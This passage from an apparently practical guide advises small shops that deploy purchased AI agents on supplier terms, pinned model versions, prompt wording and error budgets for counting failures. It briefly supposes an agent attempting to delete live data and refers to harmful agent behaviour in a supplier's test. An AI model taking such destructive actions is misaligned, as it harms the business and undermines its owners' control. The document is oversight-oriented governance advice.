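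The shop should ask its supplier to report promptly any incident involving a model the shop uses, and ask how long the supplier keeps the records an investigator would need. Ezell and colleagues' list is a good guide to these records, but some of the information exists only at the shop, which should keep its own prompts, permissions and logs. The shop should also ask which protections come with the model and which belong to the supplier's finished product. A company that builds its own agent on a purchased model may lack some of the software that greatly reduced harmful behaviour in OpenAI's test.

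Organizations can copy some good practices for free. Anthropic advises outside testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". The instruction applies whether or not the agent has access, but the claim may be false, and an agent that notices this may start to doubt everything else in the prompt.

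Frequent model changes are harder to manage. A supplier may improve a model on average but make it worse at handling the shop's refunds. The shop should ask to stay on a fixed version until it chooses to move, and for a few months' notice before the supplier retires that version. Before moving, it can test the new version on old tasks with known answers. If the new version completes 300 tasks without a failure, the shop can be 95 percent confident, by the rule of three, that the failure rate on such tasks is below about 1 percent. A small customer cannot negotiate many of these terms, but it can choose a supplier that already offers them. An insurer or trade association could also ask for them on behalf of thousands of small customers.

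An organization that deploys AI agents can limit its own production pressure with an error budget, which is a set allowance of failures. Once a team has used up the allowance, it stops new releases. Google's engineers popularized error budgets to settle arguments between developers, who wanted to release new features, and the people who had to keep the service running. The two groups agree on the allowance in advance, so nobody has to argue for caution on the day a manager wants to launch.

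Suppose the shop's agents handle 200 tasks a month and the owner allows a failure rate of 1 percent, or two failures a month. After a third failure, the shop adds no new tasks, prompts or models until somebody has found the cause. With numbers this small, chance matters a lot. If the true failure rate is half the allowed rate, the shop will still exceed the limit in about 8 percent of months, or roughly once a year. If the true rate is twice the allowed rate, the shop will stay within the limit in about 24 percent of months and won't notice the problem. Allowing six failures every three months instead reduces these error rates to about 3 and 5 percent, but the shop may then take longer to react. A company with 20,000 tasks a month would almost never make either error.

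Error budgets suit failures that are common, countable and easy to reverse, such as a badly worded email or a small refund to the wrong customer. No sensible owner would set an allowance for losing the live database, so for harm of that kind the shop should count near misses instead. A single attempt to delete live data should halt new releases, just as using up an error budget would. Someone other than the person who wants the next release should do the counting, because people under pressure find reasons to classify a failure as something else.

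Unlike Google, a shop that buys its agent has a supplier whose changes can use up the shop's budget, and it cannot halt that supplier's releases. If the old version is no longer available, the shop can only switch to another model or stop using the agent for that task. Stopping is realistic only if employees can still do the work by hand, so before the budget runs out, the owner should find out how many refunds they can process in a day.
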